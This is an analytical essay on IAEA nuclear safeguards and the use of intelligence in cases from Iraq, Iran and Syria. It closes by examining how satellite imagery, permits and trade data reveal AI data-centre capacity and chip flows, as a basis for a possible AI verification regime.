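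A graph shows which paths are possible but not which of them a state would choose. Listner, Niemeyer and colleagues (2016), in *A strategic model for state compliance verification*, add a game between a state and an inspectorate. Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty, one of Listner's co-authors, had studied such inspection games for decades. In a simple version, the state gets 0 if it complies, gains d if it completes a path undetected and loses b if inspectors catch it. With a detection chance of p, cheating does not pay if

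(1 − p)d − pb ≤ 0, which means p ≥ d / (d + b).

Suppose the invented state would lose 5 units if caught. The fast diversion path is worth 5 to it, the misused reactor 3 and the slow hidden plant 2. To deter the state, the agency needs detection chances of 50%, 38% and 29%. Its chances are 93%, 65% and 43%, which are more than enough on every path. But if the state expects a divided Security Council to do little, and so expects to lose only 1 unit if caught, the thresholds rise to 83%, 75% and 67%. The agency's detection chances are unchanged, but they now deter the state only from the diversion path.

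This is an advantage over a plain list of paths, because it ties the amount of inspection to a purpose. But someone has to choose d and b, which describe what a government wants and fears. The IAEA says that its path analysis makes no judgement about intentions, so it could hardly publish a figure for how much a member state would value a bomb. A defender of the model could reply that any ranking of paths assumes something about what the state would prefer, and that it is better to write the assumption down. That is a good reason to use games to test a plan, for example by checking whether it still works under many different input values. The case for using them to set the plan is weaker, because past estimates of even the simplest input, how long a path would take, have been uncertain and open to bias.

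### The annual plan and follow-up

The agency records its objectives for a state, and the possible measures for reaching them, in an internal document called a state-level approach. Where possible, the group lists more than one measure for each objective so that it can compare costs. For example, cameras that send data to Vienna might replace frequent visits to a storage pond if the state agrees and the power supply is reliable.

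The group uses this document to prepare a plan of activities for the calendar year, and revises the plan when something unexpected turns up. Afterwards, reviewers consider whether the planned work was enough to meet the objectives, whether inspectors did all of it and whether they did it well enough. If, for example, an inspection failed because the only licensed crane operator was away, someone has to check the material later or find another way to cover the step.

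Meanwhile, the group asks the state about anything that doesn't fit. The IAEA's examples include a scientific paper on an experiment with nuclear material that the state's accounts don't list. Most questions have ordinary answers, such as an arithmetic mistake or an outdated map, but the group has to address all of them before the agency can draw its conclusion for the year.

### What the broader conclusion asserts

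The group recommends a conclusion, an internal committee reviews it, and the Director General reports the results for all states to the Board in the annual Safeguards Implementation Report. For a state with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, the best result is the broader conclusion that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities."

The IAEA can conclude that all nuclear material in a state remained in peaceful activities only if it has found no indication that the state diverted declared material and no indication of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. It must also have done enough work to support both findings. If it has not finished evaluating whether there is undeclared activity, it concludes only that "declared nuclear material" remained in peaceful activities. A state without an Additional Protocol can get only this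 narrower conclusion.

Inspectors establish only that they found no sign of a violation, but the agency concludes that none of the material left peaceful use. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) draw a related distinction between the purpose of a safeguards agreement, which is to verify that the state complies, and the technical objective of the procedures, which is to detect signs that it does not. The agency can get from the inspectors' finding to its conclusion only by judging that its search was thorough enough. It promises "credible assurance" because absolute assurance is impossible.

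If an analyst initially sees a 2% chance that the invented state has a hidden enrichment plant, and a search with a 43% chance of finding one turns up nothing, the estimate falls to about 1.2%. The broader conclusion would very likely be true, but mainly because the analyst already thought a secret plant unlikely.

The conclusion covers one year and has to be renewed. It concerns nuclear material, so it does not rule out that someone in the country has studied bomb design, and it is not a forecast. The state benefits because the IAEA can then reduce some routine inspections at declared plants. The agency first drew the conclusion in 1999 and introduced the first tailor-made approach with fewer inspections in Australia in 2001.

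The agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 states for 2025, according to June 2026 comments on the newest implementation report by the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service. The agency was still evaluating another 63 states that had both agreements. The IAEA reported the same total of 75 for 2024, when Morocco received the broader conclusion for the first time and 61 states received only the narrower one.

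The agency can withhold the broader conclusion even when it finds nothing that raises a proliferation concern. It did so again for Ukraine, where conditions beyond the government's control prevented inspectors from verifying some declared material. Iran's case was much more serious. The agency could not draw any conclusion for 2025 about material previously declared at several Iranian facilities.

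Some countries with little or no nuclear material get no conclusion. They have an old form of the "small quantities protocol", which suspends most of the usual reporting and inspection rules. The IAEA noted in 2025 that these states do not have to submit even an initial report on their nuclear material. Such a state may well have nothing to hide, but the agency has very limited means of checking.

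### The dispute over mandate and bias

Between 2012 and 2014, Russia and several other states challenged the state-level concept. They argued that the Board had never approved it, so the agency's staff had no mandate to reorganise safeguards around it. They also feared that staff who tailored inspections to each country would treat some governments as suspects for political reasons. Intelligence from rival governments added to this fear.

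In September 2012 the General Conference asked the staff to explain the concept. The Director General, Yukiya Amano, responded in August 2013 with a report, GOV/2013/38. It left many members unsatisfied, and the staff held six technical meetings with governments in the first seven months of 2014. The longer supplementary document followed in August 2014.

On the mandate, the IAEA replied that the concept gave neither the agency nor states any new rights or duties. Inspectors would still have only the access that each state's agreements allowed, and staff could adjust only how often and how thoroughly they used it. The Board had already authorised the Director General to carry out the agreements. In 1995, long before the phrase "state-level concept" was in use, it had also endorsed the aim of checking that states' declarations were complete.

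Laura Rockwood, a former senior IAEA lawyer who helped draft the Additional Protocol, has defended the agency's authority on similar grounds. She argues that INFCIRC/153 already required the agency to check completeness, and therefore to consider the state as a whole. *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (Rockwood 2014) describes the concept as something the agency was already practising when the Board reviewed the 2013 report.

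The legal reply is convincing but limited. The agreements require the agency to keep inspections to the minimum that works and to concentrate on the most dangerous material, and it cannot do either without making choices. But the critics were right that the Board had not formally approved the concept. The Board "took note" of the 2013 report, which in diplomatic language means receiving it without endorsing it, and in 2014 the staff asked the Board only to take note.

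The charge of bias is harder to settle. The agency's main reply was a closed list of six factors that its staff may use to adapt safeguards to a state:

- the type of agreement and the conclusion the agency has drawn;
- the state's fuel cycle and technical capabilities;
- the abilities of its national accounting authority;
- whether particular measures, such as remote cameras, are workable there;
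- how well the state and the agency cooperate;
- the agency's past experience in the country.

The list leaves out a government's foreign policy, its alliances and its supposed ambitions. Even "cooperation" is fairly concrete. It includes whether reports arrive on time and inspectors get visas. But staff still have to decide how much a late report should count, and two groups could reasonably decide differently.

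Spending was already very uneven. In 2014, 53 states with the broader conclusion and a tailor-made approach held 75% of all safeguarded material and took up about half of the safeguards budget. Another 55 states, which had a comprehensive agreement but no Additional Protocol in force, held 2% of the material and took up more than 20% of the budget. Per unit of material, the agency was spending at least 15 times as much on the second group. Some of this gap is reasonable, because a visit to a small stock can cost as much as a visit to a large one, and the second group included Iran, where the agency had exceptional questions to answer. Equal spending per tonne would have its own bias, because it would send most inspectors to countries with large civilian industries, however open those countries were.

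A more practical problem was whether different groups applied the method in the same way. The agency promised uniform procedures in 2014, but its later documents suggest that this was difficult. Its list of research needs (IAEA, 2018) still included ways to derive the frequency and intensity of inspections from performance targets, to determine detection probabilities, and to evaluate comprehensively how effective safeguards were for a whole state. The agency then set up a project to improve its state-level approaches. Vincze and colleagues say the aim of both that project and Pathfinder was greater consistency.

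This supports part of the critics' case. It is evidence that similar countries could be treated differently because different people analysed them, but not that anyone favoured a political ally. Standard software should reduce the differences between analysts. Outsiders will still find it hard to rule out favouritism, because state-level approaches are internal documents and the agency discusses only the relevant parts with the state concerned, so a government that suspects it is getting more inspections than its neighbour cannot read the neighbour's plan to find out why.

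## Intelligence from other governments, and who detected past secret programmes

The states that challenged the state-level concept were worried partly about the IAEA's use of intelligence from other governments. The agency has no spies and no means of intercepting telephone calls, but several of its members have both and sometimes share what they learn. The agency calls this third-party information, and some of its most important investigations began with it.

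### Why the IAEA accepts intelligence

The agency's statute asks members to share any information they judge would help it, so a government can choose what to pass on and when. The government may be a rival of the accused state, and it may withhold a report that would clear that state.

The IAEA accepts intelligence from other governments anyway because its other methods are weakest against a state that carefully hides its nuclear work. Such a state can build a plant in a tunnel, buy parts through front companies and tell its scientists not to publish, and still fail to stop one engineer from talking to a foreign intelligence service. The IAEA also has a duty to check that declarations are complete, so it could hardly ignore a credible report of a hidden plant because of who sent it.

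Many members were uneasy about the IAEA using intelligence from other governments until the early 1990s, when American satellite images helped the agency challenge North Korea. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a recorded conversation between former agency staff, Rockwood says forged documents about Iraq revived the unease after 2003.

In the same conversation, Jacques Baute, who led the agency's Iraq team at the time, says his staff first compared each new intelligence report with what they already knew about Iraq, and found that some only repeated old facts. If a report was new and contradicted their existing understanding, they looked for more evidence in open sources and asked more questions before doing anything politically sensitive. Baute also wants analysts to assume that any report might contain a flaw and to work out what it could be.

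The last way to check intelligence is to visit the site. In Iraq, intelligence tips led inspectors to many places that had nothing to do with nuclear work. This did little harm, because the inspectors had the right to go anywhere at any time. Elsewhere, a special inspection that found nothing would embarrass the agency and make the next one harder to request.

### The Niger documents

In January 2003 President George W. Bush told Congress that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently tried to buy uranium in Africa. The main evidence was about a dozen pages of letters and other papers describing a sale by Niger. An American intelligence assessment had mentioned up to 500 tons of uranium concentrate, although the State Department's intelligence bureau called the claim "highly dubious".

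The IAEA asked the United States for the evidence and waited weeks for it, or months by Baute's account. BusinessLive (2023) reports that once Baute had the papers, he needed only a few hours and some Google searches to see that they were fake.

Anyone could have caught some of the mistakes by looking up the facts. CNN (2003) described a letter dated October 2000 on the stationery of Niger's military government of the 1980s. It carried the signature of a man who had not been foreign minister for 14 years, according to CNN's sources, or for 11, according to The Irish Times' *No answers to questions on blatant forgeries that helped spur Iraq war*. Another letter had a "childlike" signature that was clearly not the president's.

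Checking a document against public facts can expose a bad forgery but cannot prove the document genuine, because a better forger would have checked the dates. The agency therefore also compared the form, contents and signatures of the papers with those of real letters from Niger's government. It questioned the governments of Iraq and Niger, and Iraq described an official's visit to Niger in February 1999 that might have started the story. IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, ElBaradei's statement to the Security Council on 7 March 2003, reports that outside experts agreed the documents were "not authentic" and that the agency concluded the allegations based on them were unfounded.

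Several governments had given the agency documents about the supposed sale, but the story depended mainly on the same few pages, so counting each government as a separate source would have been a serious mistake. Baute was more troubled that the papers had passed through several national intelligence systems before they reached him. He suspects that officials wanted proof of an Iraqi programme and that their staff tried to please them.

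### Evidence that the accused cannot see

Baute could expose the forgery because he had the papers, but an accused state often lacks copies of the documents used against it. A government that supplies intelligence may forbid the IAEA to hand them over, since a date or a list of recipients can reveal who leaked a document.

Iran and the agency had a long dispute over the "alleged studies", documents about Iran that American intelligence obtained, reportedly on a laptop, and showed to the agency in 2005. They described three projects: making "green salt" (uranium tetrafluoride), testing explosives and detonators, and redesigning a missile's nose cone, apparently to hold a nuclear warhead. In 2008 the agency told its Board that it had much of this material only in electronic form and was not allowed to give Iran copies. Iran said the documents were forgeries. It accepted that some of the details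 were accurate, but said they concerned civilian or conventional military work.

A state that sees only a summary of the documents against it can deny what they say but cannot point out that a signature is wrong. Governments that supply intelligence can reply that copies would help a guilty state find the leaker and prepare a story to fit the evidence. Both concerns are reasonable, but the agency cannot fully satisfy them both.

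Critics also thought that the agency had been less careful with Iran's documents than with Niger's. Common Dreams (2009) objected that the agency had apparently not asked why the Iranian papers lacked security markings. According to Institute for Public Accuracy's *Is IAEA Using Fraudulent Documents on Iran?*, the agency complained in turn that Iran addressed the documents' form and not their substance. But Iran did address the substance on at least one point. The papers named the company Kimia Maadan as the designer of the green salt plant. Global Issues' *ElBaradei Foes Leak Stories to Pressure His Hand on Iran* (2009) reports that Iran produced records showing that the company existed only to build an ore-processing plant for the civilian programme. In February 2008 the agency said it no longer considered its question about the company outstanding.

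In November 2011 the IAEA nevertheless judged the information about Iran's weapons work to be credible overall. It had more than 1,000 pages of documents, and more than ten states had given it information. Given the Niger case, the number of states should carry little weight, because they might share a source. The agreement between different kinds of evidence, including purchase records, interviews and the agency's own inspections, was a better argument. In its final assessment, in December 2015, the agency concluded that Iran's coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003 had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some relevant skills.

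The agency can avoid part of the problem by using secret intelligence only to decide where to look, and by basing its findings on evidence that the state can examine. Later events in Iran show that this can work well but depends heavily on access.

### Iran, from Natanz to the stolen archive

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced in Washington that Iran was secretly building nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. The group thought Natanz was a plant for making reactor fuel. In December the Institute for Science and International Security published satellite images and identified Natanz as a probable enrichment plant. American intelligence had apparently been watching Natanz already, so the group's announcement made the site public but may not have been how it was first discovered.

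Inspectors who visited Natanz in February 2003 saw a pilot plant where Iran had installed more than 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuges, and underground halls meant for over 50,000. Iran still followed the old 180-day rule for reporting new plants, so it could argue that building Natanz in secret was legal.

Iran's account of how it had developed the centrifuges was easier to test. Iran said it had done so without using any uranium, which the agency's experts found hard to believe. They wanted samples from Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran where Iran had assembled centrifuges. Iran put them off until August 2003 and rebuilt part of the workshop in the meantime, but the samples still contained particles of enriched uranium. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium.

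Some of the particles in the samples were highly enriched, and Iran said they had come in on second-hand imported parts. The agency compared them with particles from Pakistani centrifuge parts and found that Iran was largely right. The exiles had supplied an address, but the agency's own work showed that Iran had made a false statement and then cleared Iran of a more serious suspicion. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council the following February.

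Israel provided the next major lead. In January 2018 its agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took an archive that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu described as 55,000 pages and another 55,000 digital files. Iran dismissed the archive as a fabrication. That September, Netanyahu said a second warehouse, in the Turquzabad district, stored nuclear equipment and material. Inspectors took samples there in February 2019, after satellite images showed containers leaving the site. The laboratory found chemically processed uranium, and the Board met in special session that November to discuss the finding (Wolcott, 2020, *IAEA Board of Governors Meeting, Agenda Item 3*).

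In January 2020 the agency asked to visit two more undeclared places. Iran refused for months, arguing that it did not have to answer questions based on Israeli intelligence about the distant past. The agency replied that it had assessed the information independently and that its right to ask about undeclared material did not expire. After the two sides reached an agreement in August, inspectors visited both places (IAEA 2020) and found processed uranium there too.

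These particles are much better evidence than the archive alone, because Iran could do its own analysis of samples from the same places. Iran later suggested that saboteurs might have planted the uranium. That is conceivable at one warehouse but hard to believe at several sites, particularly when satellite images showed people clearing or demolishing the sites before inspectors arrived.

The IAEA Board asked for a comprehensive assessment in its November 2024 resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*. In the assessment, delivered in May 2025, the agency concluded that Iran had kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 until 2018, and said it did not know where the items were.

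On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance for the first time in almost 20 years. Reuters' *IAEA board declares Iran in breach of non-proliferation duties, diplomats say* (2025) attributes this to Iran's many failures since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several places. The Board did not find that Iran was building a weapon, and the agency dated the undeclared programme to no later than the early 2000s.

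### Iran after the June 2025 strikes

Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined in. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran had declared a fourth, at Isfahan, on 12 June, and inspectors had planned to visit it on the 13th. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that they still had not visited it by 13 November 2026. The agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

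Before the strikes, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. At 60%, this contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between 10 and 11 of the IAEA's significant quantities. In a September 2026 report, the agency said it had lost "continuity of knowledge" of this uranium (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). Continuity of knowledge is the unbroken record of measurements, seals and cameras that lets inspectors say where material has been since they last counted it. A new count could restore only part of that knowledge. If some uranium was missing, inspectors would have to work out whether it was under rubble or in another building.

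Access briefly improved after the first war. Iran and the agency agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo in September 2025 (IAEA, 2025), and by November inspectors had returned to many undamaged facilities. On 20 November the Board passed another resolution on Iran. The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) called it illegal and accused Western governments of using the agency to pressure Iran.

A second war began on 28 February 2026 and again hit nuclear facilities. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the quarter before the Board's November 2026 meeting.

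Iran blames the attackers for the disruption. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from Iranian state media, reports the Iranian ambassador's argument that holding Iran responsible reverses cause and effect. The agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, told Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) that Iran now links the inspectors' return to a wider agreement. He replies that access is "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The agency has also tried to make a first move easier. In November it encouraged Iran to take "incremental steps", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

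Iran has good reason to worry that an inspector's report on where the uranium is would help a government plan another strike. But its safeguards agreement has no clause that suspends inspections after an attack, and without inspections Iran cannot show that the uranium is still in peaceful use.

### Syria's reactor

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building in the desert of Deir ez-Zor province in eastern Syria. The IAEA had not asked Syria about the site before then, and the United States did not show the agency its intelligence until April 2008. ElBaradei complained that nobody had come to him before the strike, when inspectors could still have looked at the building. Israel did not publicly admit the attack until March 2018.

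Intelligence therefore reached the agency too late to be much use for verification. A government with a secret source may prefer to act alone, especially if it doubts that inspectors would get in or that the Security Council would do anything.

Syria said the site was an ordinary military base. It removed the wreckage, put up a new building and allowed inspectors one visit, in June 2008. Their samples contained processed natural uranium. Syria said the uranium came from Israeli bombs, but the particles did not match what the agency would expect from munitions.

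The agency then had to work from indirect evidence. Satellite images and photographs showed that the building was similar to North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, and the site had enough pumping capacity to cool a reactor with river water. Syria had also tried to buy large amounts of graphite, which can slow neutrons in a reactor, and barite, which can shield people from radiation. Syria said the graphite was for steelmaking and the barite for radiotherapy centres. Either attempted purchase could have been innocent, but together with the building and the uranium they were difficult to explain away.

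In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor. The Board found Syria in non-compliance the next month and reported it to the Security Council. The agency could not say what three related sites were for (IAEA, 2024).

Syria let inspectors take samples at those three places in 2024, the last year of Bashar al-Assad's rule. At one, they found particles consistent with converting uranium concentrate to uranium oxide, Arms Control Today (2025) reports. In a letter of 17 July 2026, the new government told the agency about a site that Syria had never declared. Inspectors had to tear down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the uranium inside, according to Liechtenstein (2026), in *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*. They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes in fuel rods.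 The rods amount to roughly one full load for a reactor like Yongbyon's, which holds about 50 tonnes.

Excavation at Deir ez-Zor also uncovered a cooling system consistent with a reactor. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026) says that the IAEA confirmed its earlier assessment that a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor was under construction, and identified the plant that made its fuel. But *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the agency still calls a reactor only "very likely". On 9 September the Board declared by consensus that Syria was no longer in non-compliance.

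The Syrian case is an unusually good test of the agency's reasoning, because outsiders can rarely compare an inference from images, purchases and a few particles with what was there. The agency's 2011 conclusion was right, but for 15 years it did not know where Syria kept tens of tonnes of uranium, until a new government told it. Israeli officials told Axios (2026) that Israel had been watching a nuclear store called "Site 99" for two years. Some details are still missing, and Britain has asked for further updates on where the uranium came from (Farrey 2026, *Syria*).

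### Who found what first

The table compares Syria and Iran with five other states that had undeclared nuclear work.

| State | What first exposed it | What the IAEA's own analysis added |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Defeat in war, a defector and inspections under Security Council powers | A detailed account of the programme |
| North Korea, 1992 | IAEA samples that contradicted its declaration | Evidence of several reprocessing runs |
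| Iran, 2002 | An exile group, possibly after foreign intelligence services | Proof of undeclared enrichment, and later of uranium at undeclared sites |
| Libya, 2003 | American and British intelligence, then Libya's own announcement | Verification of the programme and links to other buyers |
| South Korea, 2004 | Its own declaration, with inspectors already asking questions | Evidence of plutonium work and a lead to chemical enrichment |
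| Egypt, 2004 | Open-source documents that the IAEA followed up | An account of the unreported material and experiments |
| Syria, 2007 | Israeli intelligence and an air strike | The 2011 assessment, and confirmation in 2026 |

In four of the seven cases (Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria), a source other than the agency's own analysis first exposed the programme publicly. These were the cases with large secret plants or plans for them. The agency did better in North Korea, where inspectors were already at the right site, and in Egypt, where the scientists had published their work. Once it had a lead, it was good at showing that a government's story was false.

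These cases show that a state could hide a large project from the IAEA and that samples and published papers could expose undeclared work, but not how often either happens. The seven cases are not a random sample, and a different choice of cases would change the result. South Africa, for instance, built six bombs and then disclosed them itself. Even in a random sample, four out of seven would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 18% to 90%.

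The table also cannot give a detection rate, because it includes only programmes that were detected. Seven known cases would imply about one undiscovered programme if the world detects 90% of them, but 13 if it detects 35%. The table also leaves out any government that considered a secret plant and gave up because it expected inspectors to find it, although preventing such projects is a large part of what safeguards are for.

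Of the states in the table, only South Korea had an Additional Protocol in force when its activities came to light, so the table mostly shows how the older safeguards system performed. The table also leaves out false alarms, because it lists only states that had done undeclared work. It includes Iraq's programme of 1991 but not the one that American intelligence wrongly believed existed in 2003, which makes intelligence look more reliable than it was.

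## What open sources and trade data already show about AI computing

Even without an AI treaty, researchers, journalists and prosecutors have learned a good deal about AI computing from satellite images, building permits, customs figures and company records. Most wanted to follow the industry or enforce American export controls. Since October 2022 these controls have required a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, and for years the US government refused nearly all applications. Outsiders' findings give a rough idea of how much an AI inspectorate could learn before it had any legal powers.

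### Measuring a data centre from above

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, surveys large AI data centres around the world. In November 2026 its list had 96 sites with enough power for 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads bring the total power to 19.6 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts.

Epoch AI's researchers usually read about a site before they look for it in satellite images. *Methodology* gives the example of Amazon's data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, which they first learned about from the New York Times. They searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. An AI data centre usually has cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, and few warehouses or factories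 have all three.

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power a site can use. The researchers count the cooling units and estimate the capacity of each from features such as the number and size of its fans. They worked out the relationship from the specifications of hundreds of products. Then

IT power = (capacity per unit × number of units) / cooling overhead,

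where IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Suppose an image shows 100 units of 1.5 megawatts each, and the overhead is 1.1. The IT power is then about 136 megawatts. If each chip draws 1 kilowatt, and the rest of the server and network brings this to 1.74 kilowatts, the site has room for about 78,000 chips.

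For a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, with seven cooling towers that each have two fans 5.5 metres across, this method gave a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. That is close to the figure of about 212 megawatts implied by the water flow listed in a permit. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts of total power per building, and the researchers settled on 147.

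At the sites with reference values, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of those values. But the researchers had used the same values to adjust the model, so it will probably do worse on new sites. Their more cautious figure is that 80% of their estimates of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which for the invented site means between 97 and 191 megawatts.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, although it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

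Knowing the power is not enough to know the computing capacity, because some chips do far more work per watt than others. Researchers often express capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's peak speed. The last column here divides Epoch's estimates of compute by its estimates of power:

| Site | IT power (MW) | Compute (H100-equivalents) | Per megawatt |
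|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| VNET Bayin, Inner Mongolia | 221 | 123,000 | 560 |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

A megawatt at Colossus 2 supports about two and a half times as much computing as one at Horinger, which uses less efficient Chinese chips. The researchers seldom know exactly which chips a building contains and usually infer the type from what its owner was buying at the time, so a wrong guess adds to the error in the power estimate.

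Satellite images also help check company announcements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, with press releases from its builder, Khazna. On 21 April 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April showed that parts of the site did not yet have foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August.

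Photographs taken from an aeroplane in spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at the first Colossus site, in Memphis, although permits had been offered for only 15. The discrepancy had legal consequences. After public complaints, the developer, xAI, began removing the extra turbines, and an image from October showed 12. This is similar to the IAEA's comparison of site maps with satellite images, except that inspectors could not count on being allowed to fly over a country that was hiding something.

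A large AI data centre is easier to detect from open sources than a centrifuge plant because, like a reactor, it has to get rid of a lot of heat. Analysts can also estimate its capacity from its cooling fans more precisely than they can estimate a reactor's power from its steam plume.

### How much of the world the survey covers

On 3 December 2026, Epoch's survey covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%, so the missing share could be from about 21% to 70%. The range is wide partly because the world total is also an estimate. It comes from chip companies' financial reports and from analysts because exact sales figures are often unavailable, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

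Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the coverage at 44% in September, with 86 sites. Adding ten sites had raised it by only about two percentage points, presumably because the world total was growing too. Most of the missing capacity is probably not secret. Many data centres under 100 megawatts get little press attention, and the survey leaves out most of those that opened before 2024.

Coverage is best in the United States. Texas, Ohio, Virginia, Nebraska and Iowa alone have 36 of the 96 sites. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and many local governments put the documents online. A permit typically gives the number of generators and the power of each, and sometimes includes blueprints.

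In China, the researchers depend more on satellite images. For Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, they judged which buildings were running by looking for water vapour above the cooling towers, parked cars, and the coloured smears that moving fan blades leave in an image. They also found a local government notice about the completion of one building. The estimate of 81,000 H100-equivalents assumes that about 76% of the racks are in use, which is the reported figure for the surrounding development zone. If only half were in use, the estimate would be about 53,000.

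The survey is patchier outside the United States, although it accepts smaller sites there. The largest it lists is DayOne's Nusajaya data centre in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, with 473 megawatts. As with newspapers and scientific papers, finding nothing is weaker evidence of absence in some countries than in others. A 300-megawatt site in Texas would be hard to miss, but one in a remote part of China might have no permit online and no reporter nearby.

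### What the trade figures did and did not establish

A few companies dominate the supply of AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the leading ones. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. In China, Huawei designs the leading chips and SMIC makes them. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 AI chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025.

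Memory is a particularly tight constraint on Chinese production. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Nuclear analysts rarely have an item this easy to watch, because a secret enrichment programme can buy vacuum pumps and metals from many more companies.

The finished goods are harder to track. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) explains that Nvidia classifies its AI servers under customs code 8471.50, and that its accelerators are usually shipped under 8473.30. Taiwan's trade administration publishes figures only for the broader headings 8471 and 8473, so its figures for 8471 combine AI servers with cheap laptops. Chips shipped separately fall under heading 8542, which covers all integrated circuits. Taiwan exported about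 $165 billion of these in 2024, according to the International Trade Administration's *Taiwan Country Commercial Guide*.

AI servers are unusually expensive for their weight. For example, a server that costs $300,000 and weighs 130 kilograms is worth about $2,300 a kilogram, while a $700 laptop that weighs 2 kilograms is worth $350 a kilogram. An analyst who knows the value and weight of shipments could therefore roughly separate servers from laptops. This method would not separate centrifuge tubes from tent poles if their prices were similar, and it would also fail if the seller lied about the contents.

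The figures for Malaysia attracted the most attention. In March 2025 Taiwan exported $2.4 billion worth of computers there, about 15 times as much as a year earlier. TrendForce also reports, based on a count first posted on social media, that Malaysia imported $6.45 billion worth of AI processors in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024. The rise began soon after the United States tightened its export controls on China in late 2023, so many people suspected that the hardware was passing through Malaysia to China.

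But Malaysia was also building data centres. Shilov, a technology journalist, notes that their main customers were reportedly Chinese companies, which would have had good reason to install servers there once they could no longer import them into China. A rough calculation makes it plausible that the equipment was installed in Malaysia. Epoch's cost model assumes $26 billion of computing equipment per gigawatt of IT power, so $6.45 billion of equipment would fill about 250 megawatts of data centre capacity. The Nusajaya site alone now has nearly twice that, although some of it may not have been ready in early 2025. The trade figures therefore show that a lot of equipment went to Malaysia, but not how much of it stayed.

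Singapore is a simpler case of misleading data. Nvidia attributed 22% of its sales to Singapore in the three months to October 2024, which looked suspicious for such a small country. A Singaporean minister explained that the figure counted sales billed to Singapore, and that physical deliveries to the country made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue (Fortune, 2025). Such figures also depend on accounting choices. *Random Memories from When Nvidia and Singapore Were in a Relationship*, by the anonymous blogger kakashiii111, reports that Nvidia switched in November 2025 to reporting sales by the location of customers' headquarters, and Singapore disappeared from the breakdown.

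Prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with misleading suppliers about who would use servers, in deals worth about $390 million (Fortune (2025)). The police had started investigating after an anonymous tip-off, according to The Star's *Servers likely containing Nvidia chips exported to Malaysia* (2025). They established that the servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, but the law minister said in March 2025 that nobody yet knew for certain whether they had stayed there (Fortune (2025)).

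Governments have since created some better records. In July 2025 Malaysia began to require a permit for exporting American AI chips or moving them through the country, as TrendForce's *Malaysia's AI Chip Curbs Shake Server Supply Chains* (2025) reports. The permit resembles an export declaration under the Additional Protocol, but Malaysia has no duty to share the information with an international agency.

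Individual shipment records are more informative than national totals. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, used such records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total. C4ADS counted only records that explicitly named the chips, so it mostly found shipments that had not been disguised.

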